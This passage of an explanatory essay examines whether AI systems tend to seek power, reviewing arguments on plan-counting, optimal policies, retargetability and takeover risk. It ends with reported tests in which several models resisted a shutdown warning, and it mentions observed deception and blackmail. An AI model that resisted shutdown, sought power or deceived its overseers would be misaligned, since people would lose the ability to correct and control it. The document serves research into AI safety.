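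She also argues that societies can restrain a profitable technology. Governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to phase out Freon, which damaged the ozone layer, before replacements were economically viable at scale, and the deadline forced companies to develop them. Communities could settle moral questions locally and pass upwards only those they couldn't settle, so that no single authority decides everything. If they found that the next step in AI development was too dangerous, they could agree not to take it.

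Tang also suggests that cooperation can go deeper than a truce between rivals. Mitochondria, which supply much of a cell's energy, descend from separate organisms that larger cells absorbed. The result looks like one organism from outside but still has many parts inside. She thinks a similar merger might be more stable than ordinary coexistence, which she agrees tends to end with one party taking over.

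These comparisons don't persuade plex, who argues that a human in the position of a mitochondrion might have almost no influence, and that larger agents that discarded human input would win. Giving up Freon was fairly cheap, whereas nobody has held back a technology with anything like AI's economic and strategic importance. And decisions that look good to every community might add up to something harmful, as a cancer can grow through steps that each look harmless locally. Even so, plex ended by calling Tang's work on cooperation one of the most useful approaches to the problem.

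Most of this disagreement is about how to reach a stable world and how likely that is. Neither matters to an idealised optimiser, so plex's argument affects what the optimiser chooses only if its goal requires the balance of power to survive competition.

Both of them want a system at the top that prevents disasters and leaves people free within it. In plex's view, the Culture already has such a system and is a kind of singleton, because the other Minds would unite against any Mind that did something repulsive. But by the largest-share measure, power is spread out among ten equal Minds that police one another, since each controls a tenth and the others can overrule it.

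## Is the tendency in the world or in how plans are chosen?

Tang and plex disagreed about how AI systems would behave when competing with one another. Some writers on AI risk think we can predict danger without knowing anything about the systems. In their view, nearly every plan that would achieve something very hard is dangerous, whoever chooses it, so the tendency towards power is in the set of successful plans itself.

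### Plans that succeed

Raemon presented this view in 2022 in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a paraphrase of a real conversation with Wentworth. The Wentworth character imagines an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions, and a list of all possible plans for curing cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work. He argues that most plans that might work involve acquiring resources, usually in ways that conflict with human values. It takes few bits of information to specify a process that chooses actions for their results, but a great many to specify what humans value. Each bit that a plan has to get right halves the share of plans that qualify. If respecting human values took 33 independent bits, only about one plan in 8.6 billion would respect them.

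Raemon's character suggests reading the plans and rejecting the unfriendly ones. But people may fail to recognise a harmful plan, and they may have to read an enormous number before they reach a good one.

Rob Bensinger made the claim more precise in 2023, in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI risk. He imagines drawing a random plan from all possible plans in some formal language, weighted by length, presumably so that shorter plans come up more often. All we know about the plan is that it would achieve some superhumanly ambitious goal, such as inventing a fast computer simulation of a whole human brain. Bensinger expects that carrying out this plan would very probably kill everyone.

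He gives three reasons. A task this hard usually requires knowledge and technology that would make many other dangerous things possible. A plan is more likely to succeed if it also gathers resources and removes threats. Humans are both a resource and a threat, since our bodies, food and air are useful material and we might build a rival AI.

The second reason is that gathering resources makes a plan more likely to succeed. Suppose half of all plans gather as many resources as possible and one in 1,000 of these succeeds, while the other half are more modest and one in 100,000 succeeds. Among successful plans, the first kind would outnumber the second by 100 to 1. Bensinger concludes that the danger is "in the task itself", though he accepts that a small minority of successful plans would be safe.

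Both arguments are about plans, and it takes several more steps to reach the strong form. We would have to show that power outlasts the plan and stays with one party. A plan that seizes every laboratory on Earth might return them once the simulation is running. A plan that kills everyone might leave behind machinery that has finished its work and has nothing more to decide, so that nobody holds power afterwards. We would also have to count goals instead of plans. If ninety-nine takeovers and one request all lead to the same end state, the search returns that state once, however many of the routes to it were takeovers.

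### From chess to the galaxy

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher whose debates with Yudkowsky had prompted the dialogue, tested the argument by replacing "cure cancer" with other tasks. The argument clearly fails for beating a grandmaster at chess, since chess programs already do this safely. Ngo thought it very likely failed for writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's, and probably for solving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. He was willing to accept it for taking over the galaxy. He placed tasks such as founding a billion-dollar company, curing cancer and taking over the United States in between. The argument has the same structure for every task, so something else must explain at what point the tasks become dangerous.

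Humans need a lot of independent planning to cure cancer, but Ngo suspected that this is due more to how humans think than to the problem itself. Evolution shaped us badly for abstract thinking, which is why computers beat us so easily at chess. A system with much less independence than a human scientist might also beat us at medical research.

One commenter replied that safety depends on how hard a task is and how isolated it is from the rest of the world. Proving the Riemann hypothesis is hard but isolated, while founding a company is hard and involves customers, rivals and governments. Ngo accepted this but asked why the danger should begin at that level of difficulty rather than at half or ten times that level.

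Others argued that chess is safe only because programmers restrict the search to legal moves. Without that restriction, an oracle searching for the plan most likely to win might advise you to hint to the grandmaster that you know about his affair in Madrid, so that he loses on purpose. Ngo agreed that such a system would complete the task more reliably, but said that a system can complete it very well without going this far. He was asking about the first systems able to do each task, and treated it as agreed that an arbitrarily powerful optimiser would be dangerous.

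However, an idealised optimiser doesn't need the blackmail. In some reachable end states, you win with ordinary good moves and nothing goes wrong. These states satisfy the goal "win this game" as fully as any state reached through blackmail.

Soares explained why a real oracle might still produce dangerous plans. Reality is too unpredictable for a complete plan to be written in advance. If a research project involves ten experiments with four possible results each, full instructions have to cover about a million (4¹⁰) sequences of results. The instruction "run the experiment, think about the result and decide what to do next" is much shorter, but it makes a reasoner part of the plan, so the plan's safety depends on what that reasoner wants. One commenter calculated that even in chess, a forty-move script has only a 45 per cent chance of lasting to the end if the opponent makes the expected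 reply 98 per cent of the time.

Another commenter thought the dialogue should have limited its claim to simple plans. For every short plan that builds a powerful reasoner and delegates the problem to it, there should be a long plan that directly carries out whatever the reasoner would have done. If we draw plans at random and favour short ones, the long plan is extremely unlikely to come up. A perfect search has no such bias. The plan it finds needs the right instructions only for the results that actually occur, so the best end state need not contain a reasoner.

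The commenters also disagreed about whether it matters how rare good plans are. Picking out a good plan takes about 7 bits of information if 1 per cent of plans are good, and about 33 bits if 0.00000001 per cent are. One commenter thought this a modest difference, because engineers could train a neural network to imitate people's judgements of plans and then search for plans it rates highly. A critic replied that if people need ten hours to judge each plan, finding one good plan in a hundred million would take about 100,000 years. The first commenter answered that people can also judge which of two bad plans is better, so the system can improve before it produces a good one.

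Turner thought there could be more than 10⁵⁰ bad plans for every good one. At that ratio, a judge who wrongly approved only one in a million bad plans would still approve 10⁴⁴ of them for each good plan. An idealised optimiser doesn't have this problem, because it finds the highest-ranked plan however rare it is.

### What "most plans" assumes

How rare power-seeking plans are also depends on what we count as a plan. One commenter on the dialogue compared two ways of trying to cure cancer. If a plan is a chemical mixture to inject into a patient, a power-seeking plan would need something like a mixture of tiny robots that take control of society and do research. Such mixtures are a very small share of the ones that work, and a bad mixture is far more likely to kill the patient. If a plan is a computer program to run on a server, power-seeking plans are much less unusual, because even a harmless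 program needs some influence over the outside world before it can treat anybody.

In January 2026, Turner made a general objection to arguments of this kind. He distinguished instrumental convergence, the claim that most goals give an AI reason to take similar actions, from what he called success-conditioned convergence, the claim that most plans that achieve a hard goal involve dangerous behaviour. Bensinger calls his claim instrumental convergence, but it is about plans. The strong form is about goals, but it concerns the end states they rank highest rather than the actions they give an agent reason to take.

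Turner argued that any claim about what most plans are like depends on a choice of distribution over plans, which sets how much weight each plan gets. Anyone who uses that distribution to predict what an AI will do is assuming something about how the AI generates and selects plans, which Turner calls its psychology. He uses the term for anything that affects how the AI works out its next action. An AI averse to lying would settle on different plans from one that hated people, even if both were equally determined to cure cancer.

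He accepts that the world limits what any planner can do. Someone in the middle of a hallway has a one-way door at each end, one leading to apples and the other to bananas. If they have only a few minutes, no way of thinking will let them eat both, but the hallway doesn't determine which door they take.

The world also determines what Turner calls the alignment tax, the chance of success an AI gives up by restricting itself to safe plans. Suppose the plan most likely to cure a disease works 90 per cent of the time but endangers people, while the best safe plan works 60 per cent of the time. The tax is 30 percentage points. A system that chooses plans only by their chance of success picks the dangerous one, while a system that rejects unsafe plans accepts the lower chance of success. If no safe plan could work, as with torturing everyone forever, the danger would be in the task, whereas if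 a safe plan worked just as well and was easy to find, the danger would come entirely from how the system chose.

Turner suggested that someone might reasonably defend a weaker claim, that a system optimised hard for success would choose dangerous plans by default. He did not argue that advanced AI is safe. Bensinger had already included a premise about how plans are chosen. He expects current machine learning to produce something closer to random plans than to the plans of brilliant humans. A reader of *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* questioned what "random" should mean here, because training already favours simple solutions among those that perform well.

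### Gas between two containers

A commenter on Turner's article agreed that an AI's design matters in principle, but thought a simple count of plans might still explain most of what happens. If two equal containers of gas are joined by an open sliding door, closing the door will not trap more than 55 per cent of the particles on the left. The obvious explanation is that very few arrangements are so uneven. You could in principle track every particle and move the door fast enough to let them through in one direction only, but that possibility hardly weakens the explanation.

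The counting argument is stronger when there are more particles. With 100, each equally likely to be on either side, there is about a 14 per cent chance that more than 55 are on the left. With 10,000, the chance that more than 5,500 are on the left is below one in 10²³. The commenter thought that plans might or might not behave like the gas, and that we can't tell which by pointing to other possible distributions.

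Turner replied that it is still wrong to blame the set of plans itself rather than the way we draw from it. He added that how much the selection process explains depends on the task and its alignment tax. The commenter answered that the same is true of the gas, yet we still say the arrangements explain the result.

The commenter is right that a count can be a good explanation. But we have reason to count every arrangement of the gas equally, because the particles keep colliding and mixing, and experiments confirm the predictions. A count of plans needs similar evidence that the process producing them resembles a random draw. An idealised optimiser, like the person who tracks every particle, can pick out a single arrangement from any number of others, so it doesn't resemble a random draw.

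### The best plan or a good one

The rule for choosing can matter little when we average over goals. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, show this with a version of Pac-Man that has three outcomes: a ghost catches the player, or the player reaches a cherry or an apple. There are six goals that assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. A player who takes the best outcome avoids the ghost for four of the six, and a player who takes the worst also does so for four of the six. This is the same majority we found earlier when we reassigned rewards.

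A satisficer, which picks at random from the outcomes that are good enough, also avoids the ghost two thirds of the time on average. Suppose an outcome is good enough if its value is at least 3. For the two goals where the ghost is worth 0, only the two fruits qualify, so the satisficer always avoids the ghost. For the other four, the ghost and one fruit qualify, so it avoids the ghost half the time. The average over the six goals is (2 × 1 + 4 × ½)/6 = 2/3.

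Turner and Tadepalli prove a general result for any rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the options. Suppose one set of outcomes contains n copies of another, as the two fruits contain two copies of the ghost. Then at least n times as many reassignments of the values favour the larger set as favour the smaller. The rule must respond to the goal, so the result fails for a stubborn player who always runs into the ghost. Maximising and minimising give the same majority, so that majority must come from the number of outcomes of each kind and doesn't depend on a powerful search.

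For a fixed goal, the rule for choosing plans can matter a great deal. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, designed a system called a quantilizer, presented at a 2016 workshop. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a quantilizer starts with a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a human would be to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top share, for example the top 10 per cent. If q is the share and P(a) is the base probability of action a, each action in the top share gets the probability P(a)/q, and every other action gets 0.

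Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely plans for making paperclips. In the first case, they are plans that humans might write, and only one involves seizing power, but it makes the most paperclips. In the second, 990 involve seizing power, and the other ten rank 1st, 101st, 201st and so on down to 901st by number of paperclips made. The table gives the chance that each rule picks a plan that involves seizing power.

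| Rule | 1 plan in 1,000 seizes power and ranks first | 990 in 1,000 seize power, but not the one that ranks first |
|---|---|---|
| Pick from all the plans | 0.1% | 99% |
| Pick from the top 10% | 1% | 99% |
| Pick from the top 1% | 10% | 90% |
| Take the best plan | 100% | 0% |

A perfect optimiser can therefore seize power even if almost no plans involve doing so, and it can refrain even if almost all of them do. We can learn about a system that samples from successful plans by counting them, but counting may mislead us about one that always picks the best plan.

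Quantilizers pick from the top fraction q of actions, which limits risk because no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as in the base distribution. Taylor showed that picking from the top 10 per cent causes at most ten times the expected harm of the base distribution, and picking from the top 1 per cent at most a hundred times. *When to use quantilization* adds that if no action may become more than t times as likely as in the base distribution, a system gets the most utility by picking from the top 1/t of actions. With t = 1, it imitates the base distribution.

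The protection depends on the base distribution (see the right-hand column of the table). MIRI notes that a satisficer might build a maximiser to do its work, since that is an effective way to get a good enough result. A quantilizer will tend not to do this if building a maximiser is very unlikely under the base distribution. Taylor also found that quantilizers behave badly in repeated games, where small risks can add up over many choices.

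*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies the same idea to end states instead of plans. An agent explores until it has visited every state, picks one at random from those whose observed reward is above a threshold, and stays there. The paper studies corrupt states, where the observed reward is misleading, and the agent does well if these are a small fraction of the total. To apply this to power, suppose 300 of the 1,000 states above the threshold have concentrated power. The agent would end in one of them 30 per cent of the time, whereas a perfect optimiser would end in whichever state ranked first.

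### Ties after a perfect search

The strong form assumes an idealised optimiser that always brings about the reachable end state its goal ranks highest. We therefore don't need to know how often a planner would think of that state, how long the plan to reach it would be or how likely the plan would be to work. Turner's objection to counting plans doesn't apply when a goal has a single best end state. For any such goal, we can compare the best reachable state in which power is concentrated with the best one in which it isn't. The world determines which states are reachable, and the goal determines which of these two ranks higher. The share of goals that favour concentrated power still depends on how we sample the goals.

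But the stipulation doesn't determine how to break ties. If the goal requires only a cure for cancer, for example, all the end states that contain a cure are tied. Turner and Tadepalli treat ties in two ways. One method counts a set of options as optimal if it contains any top-ranked option, so the set of end states with concentrated power and the set without it would both count. The other picks at random, with equal probability, from the options tied for first. If 600 of 1,000 tied states had concentrated power, it would pick one of them 60 per cent of the time.

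Another way to break the tie is to pick a successful plan at random, which gives more weight to states that many plans lead to. If nine plans led to each concentrated state and only one to each of the others, 5,400 of the 5,800 plans (about 93 per cent) would end in concentrated power. Success-conditioned convergence could then affect which end state we get, even though the search is perfect. A tie-break that chose the state most like the present would probably leave power about as spread out as it is now.

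## What must be added to predict an actual AI system?

An idealised optimiser needs only a goal and a list of reachable end states, but a trained system has no such list. It produces one action after another, can fail at what it attempts, and may not be pursuing any goal. Suppose the strong form held for the goal of making paperclips, so that one party controlled nearly everything in the best reachable end state. We would still need five premises to predict that a trained system would seek power.

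1. The system has goals about the state of the world.
2. It makes plans to achieve those goals and carries them out.
3. It sees that gaining power is a way to achieve them.
4. The attempt is worth its risk.
5. Nothing else the system values rules out what it would have to do.

A system can meet some of these conditions and not others. A chess program plans extremely well, but it considers only legal moves, so its plans never include seizing a data centre. Even if each condition is likely to hold, it may be unlikely that they all do. If each of the five had an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five were true of a particular system would be about a third. That risk would still be alarming for a system capable of taking over the world.

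### Goals, plans and time

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets out similar conditions in an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He thinks people often appeal to instrumental convergence too vaguely, as he did in some of his own earlier work.

In his account, an AI system has to be able to search for plans and choose between them, and its plans have to drive what it does. A language model might write a convincing plan for a bank robbery as part of a novel without following any plan of its own. The system also has to stick to its plan long enough to carry it out. And it has to be motivated at least partly by outcomes in the world, over a period long enough to gain power and then use it. A system with ten minutes to finish a coding task might benefit from more computers but may not have time to hack into any.

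Carlsmith expects companies to build systems that meet most of these conditions, because they want AI that can run a business or design and carry out an experiment. He is less sure that these systems will have long-term aims, since many useful tasks are short, though some, such as helping a company grow over the next five years, are not. A system might also develop long-term aims by accident. For example, developers who train a system to be harmless might end up with one that tries to minimise harm in the distant future.

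Ngo objects to assuming that AI systems will have long-term goals by default. He accepts that unbounded, large-scale goals give an agent reasons to seek power, but he thinks nobody understands goals well enough to claim that nearly all of them would lead to disaster.

Another commenter defended that claim with an analogy to the continents on the farthest Earth-sized planet in the galaxy. We can be confident that they don't match ours, because a match is such a small part of what is possible. The commenter thought the burden of proof should likewise fall on anyone who expects AI to be safe by default. Ngo called this circular. He thought safe goals look rare only if we already assume that goals are, by default, unbounded and about consequences.

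### An argument about optimal policies

Turner and colleagues' 2021 theorem is about optimal policies, which collect as much reward as possible. In an online exchange, Ngo told Turner that it was misguided to think about optimal policies at all. His example was humans judged by reproductive fitness. The optimal policy would come from the best possible arrangement of neurons, and we would probably be born knowing an enormous amount, but this doesn't help predict how people behave.

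Turner disagreed. He said that researchers often train agents with algorithms that provably reach the optimal policy eventually. He argued that if a design would be unsafe at the optimum, anyone who thinks it safe in practice should be able to explain why. He also thought optimal behaviour was a sensible place to start because it was easier to analyse, just as physicists often start with simplified models.

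Turner acknowledged that these proofs cover algorithms that store a separate value for every state, which nobody uses for serious tasks. Ngo replied that almost none of the proofs extend to the methods people do use, which estimate values instead. He compared an optimal policy to a cheat sheet, which is different from skill even though it can look like skill in very simple cases. He also said he knew almost nothing about the optimal policy for the strategy game StarCraft, but was confident that AlphaStar, an AI system that played it, would not take over the world. He thought Turner's idealisation was in effect like modelling a cow as infinitely heavy and so predicting a black hole.

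Turner's better reply, which didn't depend on perfection, was that most goals are easier for an agent to achieve if it stays switched on, and since we can see this, a much more capable system presumably could too. Ngo answered that the system might not have the right sort of goal, because training might produce systems that follow rules rather than plan for consequences, even if planning would earn more reward.

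Turner later added a note to the exchange, saying that Ngo had been "very right" and that not listening to him had been "a serious error" which made Turner's own work much less useful. He still thinks the theorems are informative about systems that have an internal goal and plan by it, but not about optimal policies for the reward function used in training. If so, we can't use the theorems to show that a trained system has goals or makes plans, and have to establish that before applying them.

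### Systems that a change of reward can redirect

In 2022, Turner and Tadepalli replaced the assumption of optimality with retargetability, which is how easily a change of settings redirects a decision. The settings might be a utility function, the rewards used in training or just a number.

Suppose a procedure chooses between a small set of outcomes, A, and a larger set, B. It is retargetable from A to B if we can turn any setting that leads to A into one that leads to B by swapping some of its entries. If each setting that leads to A has n counterparts that lead to B, and no two settings share a counterpart, then at least n times as many settings lead to B as to A.

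In one example, a number from 1 to 6 determines what Pac-Man does. He runs into the ghost if the number is 1 and goes for the fruit otherwise. Swapping 1 with any of the other five numbers changes the outcome, so he survives under five of the six settings, even though the procedure has no goals and doesn't optimise anything.

But a result about survival requires that the settings redirect outcomes, not just single moves. Turner and Tadepalli note that turning a steering wheel at random is different from driving to a random destination. Pac-Man soon dies if he moves at random, but if he picks a final position at random and heads for it, he usually has to stay alive on the way.

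They applied the idea to training in Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game in which the player collects keys, swords and other items in a temple full of traps. Suppose the reward depends on which items the player holds at the end. Players trained with the learning algorithm DQN never leave the first room, so changing the value of the items can't send them anywhere else.

An algorithm that can explore three rooms beyond the first is more flexible. The first room contains a key, and the other rooms give access to a sword. If the algorithm trains a player that stays in the first room, the key must be worth more than the sword, so with their values swapped, the algorithm would train a player that leaves to get the sword. Turner and Tadepalli suspect that better algorithms are generally more retargetable, because a useful algorithm can train agents for many different tasks.

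A system may not see a route to power. In the example, a player that never discovers the other rooms can't learn to prefer them. In 2022, Turner and Tadepalli similarly explained that training agents in the real world wasn't yet dangerous because the agents of the time couldn't learn the complicated actions needed to stop their designers from switching them off.

Turner and Tadepalli therefore replace optimality with the assumption that changing the settings changes which outcomes the agent brings about. They speculate that training advanced systems on different rewards would give them different internal goals. Like the 2021 theorem, their result gives every rearrangement of the settings equal weight. They accept that the result would not be concerning if the system shared human interests.

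### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to account for how training shapes an agent's goals. They began with an agent trained to play the video game CoinRun. Researchers rewarded it for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level, so the training was consistent with two goals, "reach the coin" and "reach the end". When the coin was somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

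Krakovna and Kramar define the training-compatible goal set as all the goals for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. They assume the agent learns one of these goals at random. It then meets a new situation, in which it can shut down or carry on. None of the states it can now reach came up in training, so any swap of their rewards gives a goal that still fits the training.

In their model, the agent collects the reward for shutdown only once. Suppose that reward is 8, and the agent could instead enter a room worth 0.5 per step and stay there. With a discount rate of 0.9, staying is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, so the agent shuts down. If we swap the two rewards, staying is worth 80 and shutdown only 0.5, so the agent stays in the room.

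Whenever a goal favours shutdown, the same swap turns it into one that favours carrying on. If there are n suitable rooms, each swap produces a different goal, so the goals that favour carrying on outnumber those that favour shutdown by at least n to 1. With nine rooms, at least 90 per cent of the goals that favour one or the other would lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

A room is suitable if the agent can keep returning to it and its discounted visits add up to more than one. With a discount rate of 0.9, a room where the agent can stay is suitable if it is no more than 22 steps away. With a rate of 0.99, the limit is 459 steps. A more patient agent therefore has more suitable rooms, and the proof guarantees a larger majority.

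The proof also requires that no reward is negative. Suppose the agent gets a reward of −1 for shutting down and −0.5 for each of ten steps in the room, or −5 in total. It shuts down to avoid the larger loss. If we swap the two rewards, shutting down gives −0.5 and staying gives −10 in total, so the agent still shuts down.

The model also treats the rewards of new states as unrelated to anything the agent learned, which matters even more. Suppose an agent accepted shutdown a thousand times in training. Shutdown in the new situation is a different state, so in the model it can have any reward. But a system that had learned to shut down when asked would presumably do so here too. Even the CoinRun agent carried its old habit of running to the end into the new levels.

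According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Krakovna and Kramar's result moves the idealisation "from optimality to training-compatibility" rather than removing it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) reads their conclusion narrowly, as showing only that one can construct situations where agents would very probably avoid shutdown. The proof doesn't establish how often trained systems would meet such situations.

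### How far would an agent go?

Thorstad argues that an agent could seek power without being dangerous. Hardly anyone tries to rule the world, and he thinks this is partly because most people find world domination unappealing, not just because they expect to fail.

He therefore adds a third claim to Goal Realization (power would help with many goals) and Goal Pursuit (many agents would pursue power). This claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, is that these agents would go so far in pursuing power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose power in an existential catastrophe. He argues that the usual case for AI catastrophe needs this third claim.

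This is Thorstad's "strong version" of instrumental convergence. It concerns what agents pursue, while the strong form concerns end states, so neither implies the other.

Informal arguments for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit often start from misalignment, the possibility that AI systems will have goals people don't want them to have. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but it would hardly be a threat. To endanger humanity, a system would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or care so much about something else that it would accept that outcome.

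Thorstad agrees that training can produce unwanted goals. One agent was rewarded for seeing few unwatered tomatoes, so it put a bucket over its head and stopped watering them. Another learned to value collecting keys as well as opening chests, and ignored the chests when there were plenty of keys. But he argues that examples like these often depend on very simple systems, and that none comes close to the degree of misalignment needed for a catastrophe.

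Thorstad asked GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. The model refused and gave moral reasons. Thorstad takes this as evidence that language models understand human instructions well enough to avoid such literal readings.

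The conversation is some evidence that a highly capable machine would notice what people object to. It is much weaker evidence about what such a machine would do, because the model was only describing its behaviour in an imaginary case, and a machine can know that people object to something and still do it.

Thorstad also argues that the theorems don't establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Turner and colleagues' result supports the claim that agents would resist shutdown. Such resistance would help explain why we couldn't simply turn off an agent that was already trying to disempower humanity, but the result doesn't show that an agent would try to do so. Keeping options open also doesn't necessarily require disempowering people. Thorstad borrows Gallow's point that an agent might lose options if there were fewer other agents to interact with.

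His Dreamland example, a closed network of harmless states such as counting sheep, creates a dilemma for defenders of the theorem. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour going there. If agents would really go, we could make them harmless by telling them about Dreamland. If they wouldn't, because they see little difference between counting one sheep and counting another, then the number of states is a poor guide to what agents want, and the argument that they would avoid shutdown also relies on counting states.

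Thorstad has another objection to rearranging an agent's values. Suppose you would rather help an old lady across the street than rob, blackmail or murder her. There are 24 ways to rearrange your values for these four outcomes, and 18 of them put a crime first. If we added 97 more crimes, a crime would come first in 100 of every 101 rearrangements. You would be no more likely to commit one, because your values didn't come from a random draw.

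Krakovna and Kramar partly answer this objection by keeping only the goals that fit an agent's training. But they again allow every rearrangement in new situations, so the objection still applies.

Thorstad concludes that the leading arguments fail to establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which leaves open whether it is true. The claim is about a wide range of agents, so even if it is false, a single system with unusual values and enough power might be able to cause a catastrophe.

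### When taking power is worth the risk

Carlsmith agrees that having some reason to seek power isn't enough. He compares the best plan that involves "going rogue", or gaining power in ways people didn't intend, with the best plan that doesn't. His example is an employee who could hack into her company's payment system. She thinks she has a 50 per cent chance of getting away with about $10 million, but she would have to lie and steal, and then live abroad under a new identity if she succeeded. If she failed, the police might catch her.

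We can write her choice as a formula. Let p be the chance of success, A the value she places on the life she would have afterwards, and I how much she dislikes what she has to do to get there. Let F be the value of failing and S the value of keeping her job and staying honest. Stealing is rational for her if

p × (A − I) + (1 − p) × F > S

Suppose A is 100, I is 30, F is 0 and S is 50. With an even chance of success, stealing is worth 35, so she stays honest. She would steal if the chance of success rose above about 71 per cent. Raising I to 60 would keep her honest even if she were certain to get away with it.

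The same reasoning applies to an AI system, and people can change most of these numbers. Better security lowers the system's chance of success, and training might make it more averse to deception. Carlsmith compares this to crime prevention, where societies make crimes harder to commit and teach children that crime is wrong.

He thinks classic arguments about AI risk skip much of this analysis by assuming a system so powerful that it could take over the world easily and in many ways. Such a system can ignore the small chance of failure, and its inhibitions matter less because it can look for a route that doesn't conflict with them. Suppose each route has a 10 per cent chance of being acceptable to the system, independently of the others. With one route, it will probably find nothing acceptable, but with 50 it has a 99.5 per cent chance of finding at least one. Even a slight preference for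 ruling the world over the best alternative would then be enough for it to try to take over.

That calculation assumes that different inhibitions block different routes. An aversion to lying might block only some routes, but an aversion to ruling people against their will would block them all. Thorstad's point about world domination being unappealing concerns the second kind of aversion, so having more routes to choose from doesn't answer it.

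Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligent system would be able to take over easily, especially if AI improves very quickly. But he doesn't think this is inevitable, because slightly weaker AI systems would already exist, and people could use them to improve security and monitor the new system. Rival developers might also have systems nearly as powerful.

However, the AI systems that people relied on for protection might work together to take power, or each might stop following instructions for its own reasons. Carlsmith therefore expects humanity to end up depending on AI systems not choosing to seek power, on people successfully limiting what those systems can do, or on both. He and Thorstad agree that we can't infer that AI systems will take over just because power is useful. But Carlsmith thinks the other conditions for a takeover could become easier to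 meet as systems grow more capable.

### A developer's objection

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, criticises the step from theory to prediction in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He also rejects the view that AI systems can't become dangerous because developers train them to follow instructions. Developers have already seen deception, blackmail and other unwanted behaviour.

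Amodei also rejects the view that training will inevitably produce systems that seek power. According to that argument, developers train a system on many tasks, such as writing apps, proving theorems and designing drugs. Gaining power helps with many of these tasks, so the system learns to seek power in general and goes on to do so in the real world. Amodei calls this a "vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" that people mistake for proof. After more than a decade of working with AI systems, he thinks it is very hard to predict from first principles how they will generalise.

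Amodei objects in particular to a hidden assumption that an AI system pursues a single, narrow goal and chooses actions only for their results. According to Amodei, Anthropic's research suggests that AI models are much more complicated. They first train on a huge amount of human writing and pick up many humanlike motivations, or "personas", from it. Later training seems mainly to select among these rather than give the model an entirely new goal. It can also teach a model how to do a task, so the model doesn't have to work out every method from the intended result.

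Amodei runs a company that builds these systems, so he has direct experience of them, but he also stands to benefit if people believe that developers can manage the risk. His objection is strongest against people who think disaster is certain, and weaker against Carlsmith, who allows for several motives and asks how they combine.

Amodei still doesn't conclude that AI is safe, because he thinks some of the strange behaviour that training produces will be coherent, persistent and destructive, whatever the cause. A system might imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction, decide that humans deserve to die because they eat animals, or conclude that it is playing a video game in which the aim is to defeat everyone else. It might also acquire a power-hungry personality, like that of a person who enjoys being an evil mastermind more than achieving the goals of the schemes.

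An AI system with a power-hungry personality wouldn't need to see power as a means to something else. It could seek power even if one of the five premises were false, so refuting a premise wouldn't show that every system is safe. But such a system wouldn't be evidence for the strong form, because its desire for power would come from its personality and not from a goal that doesn't include power.

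### Stronger searches

The strong form can still be useful as a limit case. In the formula for the employee's choice, if success is certain (p = 1) and she has no inhibitions (I = 0), the condition for stealing reduces to A > S. For an AI system, this means comparing the best outcome it can reach by taking power with the best it can reach without it. The strong form involves a similar comparison, between end states with and without concentrated power. The two comparisons can differ because a system that took power might not keep it.

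As a system searches through more plans, it may get closer to this limit. Suppose, as in the example with quantilizers, that one plan in 1,000 leads to permanently concentrated power and that such plans score highest. If the system draws ten plans at random and carries out the best one, there is about a 1 per cent chance that it will choose a plan that concentrates power. If it draws 1,000, the chance is 63 per cent, and with 10,000 it is more than 99.99 per cent. Developers who tested only the version that draws ten plans might conclude that the goal was safe.

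If the strong form is true, then for most goals the danger grows as the search gets closer to perfect, even when weaker systems behave well. If the best plan leaves power spread out, the danger shrinks as the search improves.

Ngo's objection to optimal policies applies to this warning too, because a limit case is useful only if real systems approach it. Amodei expects AI systems to become more coherent as they take on longer tasks, but a coherent system may still have many motives and follow rules about how it carries out its tasks. It could become far more capable without ever choosing actions solely by the end state they lead to.

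Before giving a powerful search any goal, developers can still ask whether that goal's best end state would concentrate power. If it would, they need a safeguard that doesn't depend on the search being weak.

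## What have actual AI systems been seen to do?

Since 2025, researchers have tested AI models in situations where staying switched on, or taking something without permission, would help them finish a task. Some models did these things, but it is harder to establish why. A model might be seeking power, following muddled instructions, or simply trying to finish the task.

### Maths problems and a shutdown warning

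Thorstad describes the best-known shutdown test in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, of the research group Palisade, gave thirteen models a series of maths problems, and each model used a command to fetch the next one. Partway through, the model saw a warning that its next use of the command would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

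Adding an instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate of shutdown resistance to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When the instruction put shutdown above everything else, Grok 4 still resisted 2 per cent of the time. Thorstad concludes that the problem lies largely with one model. That is fair for cases where models were clearly told to allow shutdown, but without that instruction o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often as Grok 4.

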